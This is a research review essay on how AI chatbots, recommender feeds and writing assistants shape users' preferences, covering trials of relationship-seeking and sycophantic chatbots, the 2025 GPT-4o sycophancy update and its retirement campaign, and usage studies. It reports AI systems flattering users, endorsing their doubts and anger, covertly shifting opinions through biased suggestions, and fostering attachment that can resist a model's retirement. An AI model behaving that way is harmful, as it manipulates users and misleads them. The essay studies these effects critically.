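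The researchers varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship by using a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it was writing. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. They used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. They chose steering over written instructions, which would have been easier, because users can persuade a chatbot to ignore instructions. In tests with simulated requests to change style, the steered model's behaviour moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models following written instructions.

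Each participant also had a randomly chosen topic (personal problems or British politics) and a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured both, and compared everyone who had a relationship-seeking version (a positive strength) with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one (a negative strength).

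| Measure | Average difference (relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding) | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant | Little change in the difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions |
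| Feeling understood by the chatbot (0–100) | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant | Measured only before and after |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant | Measured only before and after |

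The engagement advantage fell because participants grew tired of the friendly versions and got used to the cold ones. The two effects were about equal in size, with ratings of the friendly versions dropping by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rising by 0.19.

Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about two points a week across all versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may therefore be ordinary regret at the end of a routine, and random assignment can't rule this out because everyone's month ended. The six-point difference between the versions isn't affected, because participants in every version faced the same ending.

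Of these measures, the wish for future companionship is the closest to an induced preference. Before and after the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI. Adjusted for first ratings, the final ratings of those who had a friendly version were 5.83 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Talking about personal problems instead of politics had a similar effect, of 7.5 points.

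Two findings count against the explanation that these people simply discovered that they enjoy this sort of company, but neither is decisive. The first is that the friendly versions' engagement advantage shrank, although people still found them 4 points more engaging at the end. The second comes from another trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,506 other people had a single session and answered the same question about a month later. The friendliness of the chatbot made no detectable difference to their wish for companionship. If one pleasant conversation were enough to reveal a hidden taste, some effect should have remained. However, the people in the main trial answered on their last day of use, so an effect that wears off within a month would produce the same pattern.

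The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, which limits every comparison between the trials. For example, the odds that someone chose to say goodbye to the chatbot were about twice as high after a month as after one session. But people who sign up for a month of daily conversations, and complete it, may be more likely to say goodbye anyway. Participants who felt sadder about the end of their conversations were also more likely to want AI companionship later, but the researchers didn't randomise sadness either, so the link may not be causal.

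Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, 25% would show this pattern by chance, so the overall figure is hard to interpret as a sign of growing dependence. The difference between groups is better evidence. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more developed this pattern.

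Friendliness increased attachment only up to a point. Most of the effects peaked at a strength of +0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set to about +0.3, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the peak.

The null result on wellbeing is quite precise. The interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average difference between the friendly and cold versions. The result doesn't show that using a chatbot has no effect on wellbeing, because everyone in the main trial used one.

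### What a rating of one conversation misses

Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgements of single replies or conversations. This is like collecting every rating in the first session, when the friendly versions had their 11-point advantage. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to just over a third of that.

Suppose a developer has to choose between a friendly manner and a plainer one that leaves room for better explanations. Users value the explanations at 6 points throughout, but the value they place on friendliness falls from 11 points in the first session to 4 after twenty sessions. They would therefore prefer the friendly version by 5 points at first and the plain one by 2 points later. A developer who trained only on first-session ratings would choose the version that regular users like less, even if there were no errors in the ratings or the training.

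If the developer waits a month to ask users what kind of product they want, their answers will partly reflect what they have been using, because the friendly chatbot has also increased their wish for AI companionship by then. Asking later would still help for engagement.

The developer's choice of feedback signal also matters. A rating given straight after a conversation mostly measures liking. Whether someone comes back the next day also depends on wanting, and in this trial signs of wanting grew as the extra liking shrank. A company that switched from ratings to return visits because it cared about the long term could therefore reward attachment.

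### Why time spent is a poor guide

Many people cite an earlier trial by MIT and OpenAI, which also lasted four weeks, as evidence that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned the mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

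People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events such as a breakup in the second week. The questions they registered in advance, listed in the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), are about the mode and the kind of conversation.

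Even the results for voice are less secure than they look. At equal amounts of use, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But voice also affected how much people used the chatbot. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal use therefore compares different kinds of people, because six minutes a day is about average for the engaging voice, but a text user who talks that long is unusually keen.

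Every group in Fang and colleagues' experiment used a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the small drop in loneliness across all the groups.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery might change what people think as well as what they want. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that didn't.

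Participants who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

Two experiments, involving 1,605 people, found larger effects using imagined conflicts. Participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, then read one reply. When they wrote to the other person in the story, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI,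 but it influenced them just as much.

The comparison group makes the results for real conflicts harder to interpret. In an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No outsider had judged these conflicts. Some people in the second group may have had nothing to apologise for, and the chatbot may have made them feel guilty anyway. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge their own conduct, but it can't show which group's judgements were more accurate.

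The participants' wish to return isn't good evidence of a new preference either. People liked being told they were right long before chatbots existed, and these participants had found a convenient way to hear it. Chatbots trained on simulated ratings exploited the same liking. The result is still worrying for developers who learn from ratings, because users gave the higher score to the chatbot that left them less willing to mend a quarrel.

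A later set of studies ran for longer and added a neutral chatbot and a group without AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. The topics involved questionable plans, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, which made bad advice more likely.

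Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. This may reflect the difference between the two chatbots rather than a change in what people want from advice, because each week's question was about the participant's own chatbot. People who had always liked sympathetic advisers would rate the flattering chatbot higher even if their preferences hadn't changed. The difference appeared early, which is consistent with this explanation.

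Over the three weeks, the flattering group's satisfaction with their real social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Since random assignment should have given both groups equally good friends, the flattering group was apparently judging similar friends by a higher standard. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more from everyone else. Cowan thought washing machines similarly raised the standard for a clean shirt.

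Another possibility is that a chatbot that always takes users' side makes them think worse of the people they complain about. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with another 1,099 people and found no increase in blame, though only after a single conversation. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory. If the flattering chatbot had raised people's standards, the effect might be expected to show most clearly in how well they felt other humans understood them, but the chatbot didn't significantly reduce this.

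The effect is small in any case. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the flattering group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The results of the two longer trials differ on one point. Over the weeks, participants came to feel slightly more understood by the chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and slightly less understood in Kirk and colleagues'. The studies covered different models, topics and countries, so it is hard to say which result is typical.

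Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

A writing assistant can influence people without giving any advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts tended to favour that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

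Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether autocomplete suggestions change people's views only by giving them new information. In their study, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group received suggestions in favour of testing as they typed, another read a list of the same arguments before they began, and a third had no help. Compared with the unaided group, those who received suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale. The list had a weaker effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

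A second experiment with 1,097 people recorded their opinions weeks in advance and again found a shift towards the assistant's position. Telling people about the bias, whether before or afterwards, made no difference. Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had affected them, so asking users whether a system has influenced them is not a reliable test.

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their views moved too. This suggests that seeing the suggestions is enough to shift people's views. But these participants chose to refuse the suggestions, so they aren't a random group and may have differed from other writers to begin with.

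*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, though its evidence isn't strictly causal. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas came up, so they had no chance to agree with others. On this account, each opinion a writer adopts is sincerely her own, and might even count as revealed, but her overall position depends on the assistant. If so, the effect could fade as she meets the missing arguments elsewhere. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so their results don't show whether it does.

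With opinions, it is hard to tell whether someone's view has become worse or merely different. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* avoids this problem by using a task with correct answers. Participants judged whether a group of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. They had a slight bias at first, but lost it with practice. They then saw the answers of a biased AI, and when it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their own judgements became more biased as a result. The task did not involve taste or hidden needs, so self-discovery cannot explain all of the influence in these experiments.

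### Experiments on live feeds

In the best-known experiments on social media feeds, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta before the 2020 American election to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The trials involved more than 20,000 people on each platform and lasted three months. Users without ranking spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their views on issues and their feelings about the opposing party didn't measurably change.

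In a companion trial with about 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third. That had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

In 2025 Liu and colleagues published four experiments in which almost 9,000 people used an imitation of YouTube with real videos. They gave some viewers politically slanted recommendations and others balanced ones, and found limited effects on viewers' opinions about policy. They argued that the burden of proof now lies with people who blame YouTube's algorithm for leading viewers towards extreme videos. An earlier study of real browsing records by Chen and colleagues wasn't randomised, but its findings were consistent with theirs. Most viewers of extremist channels already held resentful views, and many subscribed to the channels or arrived from other sites.

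Two experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The order of posts can therefore affect users, but the researchers designed their order to have an effect, whereas the Meta trials tested Meta's ordinary ranking.

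The other experiment may explain some of the null results. In 2023 Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

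The Meta trials only switched ranking off. This would make no difference if the feed had never changed its users, or if it had already changed them in a lasting way. Perdomo and colleagues' basic model assumes that users return to their old tastes as soon as the system is changed back, but on X they apparently didn't during those seven weeks.

### Small effects or short trials

These results can be read as showing that systems change people only slightly. The feed trials were large enough to detect modest effects and mostly didn't find them. The chatbot trials did find effects, but these were typically about a fifth of a standard deviation or a few points out of 100, and were often measured against a chatbot built to be unusually cold or critical. People's friends, jobs and settled opinions also continue to influence them when they use an app.

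On the other reading, the trials were too short and measured the wrong things. Party loyalty is among people's most stable attitudes, and a feed could greatly change what someone wants to watch without affecting how they vote. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking during the election period, so the trials may have tested an unusually mild version of the algorithm. Each trial also changed a few people's feeds while their friends' feeds stayed the same, so it couldn't detect changes that happen to everybody at once.

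The length of a trial is harder to argue about, because nobody knows how effects add up over time. Suppose a system shifts some preference by 0.02 standard deviations every three months, a change that even a very large trial would probably miss. If the shifts accumulated for ten years, they would total 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large change, but if each wore off before the next, the total would never exceed 0.02. Kirk and colleagues found both patterns, as the extra engagement faded within a month while the sadness at parting grew.

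The null results are strong evidence that an ordinary feed does not quickly transform its users' politics. Few of the trials measured what people come to want from the system itself, so the results are weak evidence about that. Kirk and colleagues did measure it, and found a shift of almost six points after only four weeks.

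## Records from AI systems in public use

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study used a chatbot for four weeks, but some people had used GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for more than a year when OpenAI first withdrew it. Companies have records of millions of people using such systems for their own problems. However, nobody assigned those people to a system at random, the systems changed during use, and the companies decide which records outsiders may see.

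### An update that its testers liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people and, as OpenAI later admitted, also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially judged that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

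In OpenAI's tests before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the users' reaction. This is roughly what one would expect from Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated ratings. But OpenAI published no figures and had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

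The episode is weak evidence that users changed. People already liked agreement before the model moved towards giving them more of it, and four days is very little time to develop a new preference. User feedback after the launch helped to convince OpenAI that something was wrong. Perhaps people discovered that they disliked flattery once they got a lot of it, which would be a revealed need, or perhaps the people who complained were not the ones who had enjoyed the test version.

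In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this change would reward friendliness less if its appeal soon fades, but could also reward a chatbot for making people attached to it.

### Removed, restored and retired

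On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People were posting petitions and farewells within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar purposes, and 6% did both. One user insisted that a companion called Rui would not be Rui on any other model. Another, who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, said that losing it without notice was a huge blow.

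The business owner's complaint is mostly about user adaptation, because the owner wanted the same creative work as before but had come to produce it in a way that relied on how one model usually responded. The attachment to Rui is harder to classify. The user could not have wanted Rui in particular before Rui existed, but may have wanted such a companion for years or come to want one only by talking to GPT-4o.

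The removal may also have created some of the demand. Psychologists have found that people resist more strongly when somebody openly takes an option away from them. In Lai's sample, 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. Some of the campaigners may therefore have cared more about having a choice than about this particular model. Demand that appears because a company withdrew something is poor evidence of how a year of use had changed people.

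OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that their feedback had directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a choice of tones and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This step in the story comes closest to co-evolution, because a liking for one model became a requirement for its successors. It would be a full turn of the task-artifact cycle if GPT-4o had created that liking, but people may always have preferred a warm manner, in which case OpenAI only discovered an existing preference.

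OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users, so people with free accounts presumably couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option, and they had to select it instead of the default. The figure also doesn't measure what other users wanted, since some will have preferred GPT-5.2 and others will never have opened the model menu.

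### What the campaigners wanted

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, to sort the posts into them. About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count in two categories. The last column below adds explanations that each reason does not rule out.

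| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason | What it could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% | Revealed need or induced change |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% | An old taste, a revealed need or induced change |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | A reaction to the removal |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | User adaptation, or a worse successor |
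| Public value and social ethics | 25% | General views about AI |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | User adaptation or induced change |

Wu interprets many of these reasons as value that formed through long use. That is plausible, especially for a shared history, which couldn't have existed before the system did. But the posts contain no measure of what their writers wanted before they used GPT-4o. Someone who first tried it in July 2025 and liked its style at once would give the same reason as someone whose taste had shifted over a year.

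The sample also consists of people who chose to campaign, since anyone who switched to GPT-5 without complaint had no reason to use the hashtag. The same problem affects Wu's finding that only 2.3% of usable posts were mainly about alternatives. The share may be low because campaigners found no alternative acceptable, or because people who found one stopped posting.

Many campaigners called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested that complaint and reported that the newer models were just as empathetic as GPT-4o by a clinical standard. If so, people may have been judging the newer models by expectations they had formed while using GPT-4o. They may also have missed something about it that a clinical assessment doesn't cover, such as a familiar turn of phrase.

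The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Protests are also feedback, and a company that always gave in to them would tend to keep the models that produced the strongest attachment.

OpenAI could test how much of the preference for GPT-4o came from using it. It could ask people who joined after August 2025, and so never had GPT-4o as their default, and people who had used it for a year to compare it with a newer model in a blind test. If the newcomers liked GPT-4o just as much, long use would not be needed to explain the preference. If only the long-standing users preferred it, use might have changed their taste, or the people who disliked it might have already stopped using ChatGPT.

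### Experienced users and the ones who left

The same difficulty affects a comparison in the March report of the Economic Index, which tracks the use of Anthropic's AI model Claude (Anthropic, 2026). In conversations from one week in February, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to be using Claude for work. They also tended to go back and forth with it on a task instead of handing the whole task over.

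Claude also judged their conversations successful more often, by about 5 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the country and the kind of use. A gap within the same task looks like user adaptation. For example, these users may want the same financial analysis as newcomers but have learned how to ask for it.

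The greater use for work is more ambiguous, because Anthropic can't see the people who signed up a year ago and then left. Suppose 50 people join for work and 50 for personal use, and nobody switches from one to the other. If 5 work users and 20 personal users leave, the share of work users still rises from 50% to 60% (45 of 75). Early adopters may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, and its comparisons within tasks rule out only the simplest versions.

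Totals for the whole service can mislead in the opposite direction. Between November and February, the share of personal conversations on Claude's consumer service rose from 35% to 42%, although experienced users had fewer personal conversations than new users. Many casual users had just joined, and students on winter break were using Claude less for coursework. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that Claude was gradually drawing people into discussing their private lives.

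### Work that nobody would have done

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. They mentioned dashboards, documentation, extra testing and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* may have overstated the share of the work that no one would have done without Claude. The question offered five bands as answers, and the lowest was 0–20%, with no separate option for none. If the analysts used the middle of each band, a company in which Claude had led to no new work would have been counted as 10%.

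If the estimates are right, the extra work is a change in practice that Claude caused. It is less clear that anyone wanted anything new. Some of the work was fixing "papercuts", small annoyances that engineers would normally have left at the bottom of the list. These fixes resemble the hospital's plan to offer cancelled slots to other patients, which everybody wanted but nobody had funded. One engineer reported a discovery about their own taste. They had always thought they enjoyed writing code, and now think they enjoy having the result.

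Demands from other people are a more plausible example of a new want. In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, a software developer said project managers had started setting harder and harder work once AI arrived. Cowan thought the standard for a clean shirt rose in the same way, though the evidence here is one person's account.

Scientists may be developing a new need in a similar way. If AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, the bottleneck in research may move to later stages such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

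If AI gave a laboratory more ideas than it could test, its need for faster testing would be an induced change, like the clinic's need to sort referrals by urgency. But a backlog of untested ideas also grows when a grant runs out or a technician leaves, so you couldn't tell the cause from its length alone. A longer backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign. A laboratory that goes from 10 ideas and 8 tests a year to 20 ideas and 12 tests is testing more, even though its backlog grows by 8 a year instead of 2.

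### Developers who would not work without AI

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a better method to measure the effect of AI on work. It asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). AI's popularity later made this method harder to use.

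METR began a second study in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) reported in February that this time tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR warned that the figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved, because more developers were refusing to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden it.

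This hides some of AI's benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. If AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't speed up the rest, it saves 5 hours out of 20, or 25%. If she keeps three of the tasks AI speeds up out of the study, the measured saving is 2 hours out of 14, or about 14%.

One participant compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This could mean that using AI had made the participant less tolerant of tedium, or that the participant had always hated tedium and had finally found a way round it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes that the refusals were mainly due to developers' higher expectations of AI, and that the pay cut contributed.

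Either way, the spread of AI was removing the comparison group METR needed to measure AI's effect. Unlike Zeta's recruits, who couldn't judge the old way of working because they had never known it, METR's developers knew it well and didn't want to go back to it.

METR is considering several new experiment designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, might persuade more people to comply. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but it wouldn't capture how some now choose different tasks because they have AI. Having each developer use AI for everything or for nothing would deal with many of the withheld tasks, but more developers would refuse. METR could also vary the pay at random to find out how much it takes to make a developer give up AI for a week. That price would probably rise from year to year, though better tools could raise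 it even if the developers hadn't changed.

### Thumbs-up for conversations that people may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that might give the user a false picture of reality, or in which the user handed over to Claude a moral judgement or a decision that depended on personal values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which is still up to 1,500 in the sample. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

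In one pattern, people repeatedly asked the AI for romantic messages and it gave them complete scripts, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. Some users who sent messages the AI had drafted later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also found that rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Training on these ratings would therefore reward the behaviour, and other training data may not correct it. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes favoured the riskier reply. If the baseline includes every topic, part of the difference may arise because people give a thumbs-up more often for help with a breakup than for help with a spreadsheet. Comparing conversations on the same topic would test this.

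The risky conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Users may have come to trust AI more, which could be an induced change, or different people may have started giving ratings, which could explain the rise even if no individual user changed. Their privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they couldn't track users across conversations.

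Ratings also depend on the design of the product. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) documented how 32 AI products ask for feedback. Common faults were feedback tools that were hard to find, unclear wording and little benefit to users from responding. Frik and colleagues worked with eBay, which owned six of the products and supplied the 24 experts who rated a selection of them, so their ratings aren't independent of the industry. But the faults matter to anyone who treats feedback as a record of preferences. If a company moves the thumbs-up button from a hidden menu to a place beneath every reply, more casual users will click it. The proportion of positive ratings could then change even if no user's opinion did. A thumbs-up alone also doesn't show which part of a reply the user liked.

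### Following the same people for months

A passing mention of depressive thoughts means something different if the user has made similar remarks increasingly often since the spring. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Long-term Measurements* to argue that tests of single sessions miss gradual changes, and that researchers should measure the same people over months. Randomised trials can do this, but some participants drop out, and those who remain know that researchers are observing them.

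Mitchell and colleagues therefore want to supplement psychological questionnaires with models that estimate people's answers from what they write, though they concede that the estimates are weak approximations. They also want developers to use long-term measures in training. This could repeat the problem with the hearts on Meta's chatbot. A system trained to raise a wellbeing score based on users' messages could learn to make people write more cheerfully, so developers would need a separate measure, kept out of training, to check whether anyone felt better.

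AI companies are in the best position to follow people for months. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their recent sessions, so it didn't rely entirely on what people said about their own use. But about 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so people who had tried Claude and given up were again missing. It had also changed how it sampled and classified conversations, because long tasks carried out by agents had replaced many of the chats its earlier methods were built for. Trends measured across that change may partly reflect the new method.

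The models change as well, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. According to Wu, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional exchange to a different model, whichever one the user had selected. OpenAI's release notes list a change to the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant three days before GPT-4o's retirement. Fabes and colleagues point out that a silent update can change how a relationship with a chatbot feels without the user knowing why. A researcher who noticed someone confiding less in ChatGPT would need to know which model had written each reply, but Lai and Wu had only public posts to work from.

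Outside researchers are gaining some access to usage data. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of aggregate data on how people use Claude. Aggregate data is little help in following individuals, but companies could run a proper comparison themselves, since they already test updates on small groups of users. They could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for six months, then ask that group and users of the new version to judge the same set of replies. Some users would object to missing the improvements, as METR's developers did, and it would be worth recording how many.

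## Which preferences an AI system should be checked against

Suppose a company runs that comparison and finds that people who have used the new version for six months prefer its replies, while people who stayed on the old version don't. Because the company assigned the versions at random, it knows that using the new one caused the difference. But it still has to choose which preferences to check the new version against.

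Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which preferences to use, each written as an objective that a system could maximise. A checker could use the same formulas to score a system afterwards. In the formulas below, R(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

Two of their examples show how much the choice of preferences matters. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until a recommender converts him. Derek, in an example adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate being a poet.

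| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ*, t), where θ* is a state that somebody has chosen | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t) | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step |
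| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Σ R(θ, t), weighting each θ by its probability at step t without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Constrained | Σ R(θₜ, t), provided that θ develops as it would without the system | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Agreement | Σ R(θ, t) must be at least as high as without the system for every reachable θ | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

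The table assumes that Bob starts unconverted and that the system looks at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic objective. Carroll and colleagues think the system should leave both men alone, though they accept that readers may disagree.

### A snapshot of the person

Checking an AI system against someone's **initial** preferences can keep them in a life they come to hate. Later preferences can't affect the score, so the system seems to have no reason to change them, but it also ignores them if they do change. Derek's initial self gives high scores to a life of poetry, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there. The poet he becomes gives every step −10, and none of those scores count. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can make the later self as miserable as one likes without affecting the result.

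The initial objective can also cause lock-in, where a system holds people to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he starts using the recommender, it will keep showing them to him. If he stopped believing in them, it would convert him back. Asking him regularly what he wants might not help, because a believer who sees conspiracy theories every day will probably ask for more.

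Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whichever job they do. One player initially cares only about the team's score and carrying plates, but notices an onion that would be easy to drop into a pot on the way past. A robot helper that serves the player's initial preferences would block the player from picking up the onion, even though adding it to the pot would help the team, because the player would come to enjoy handling onions. Under the real-time objective, the robot would block the plates instead, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy.

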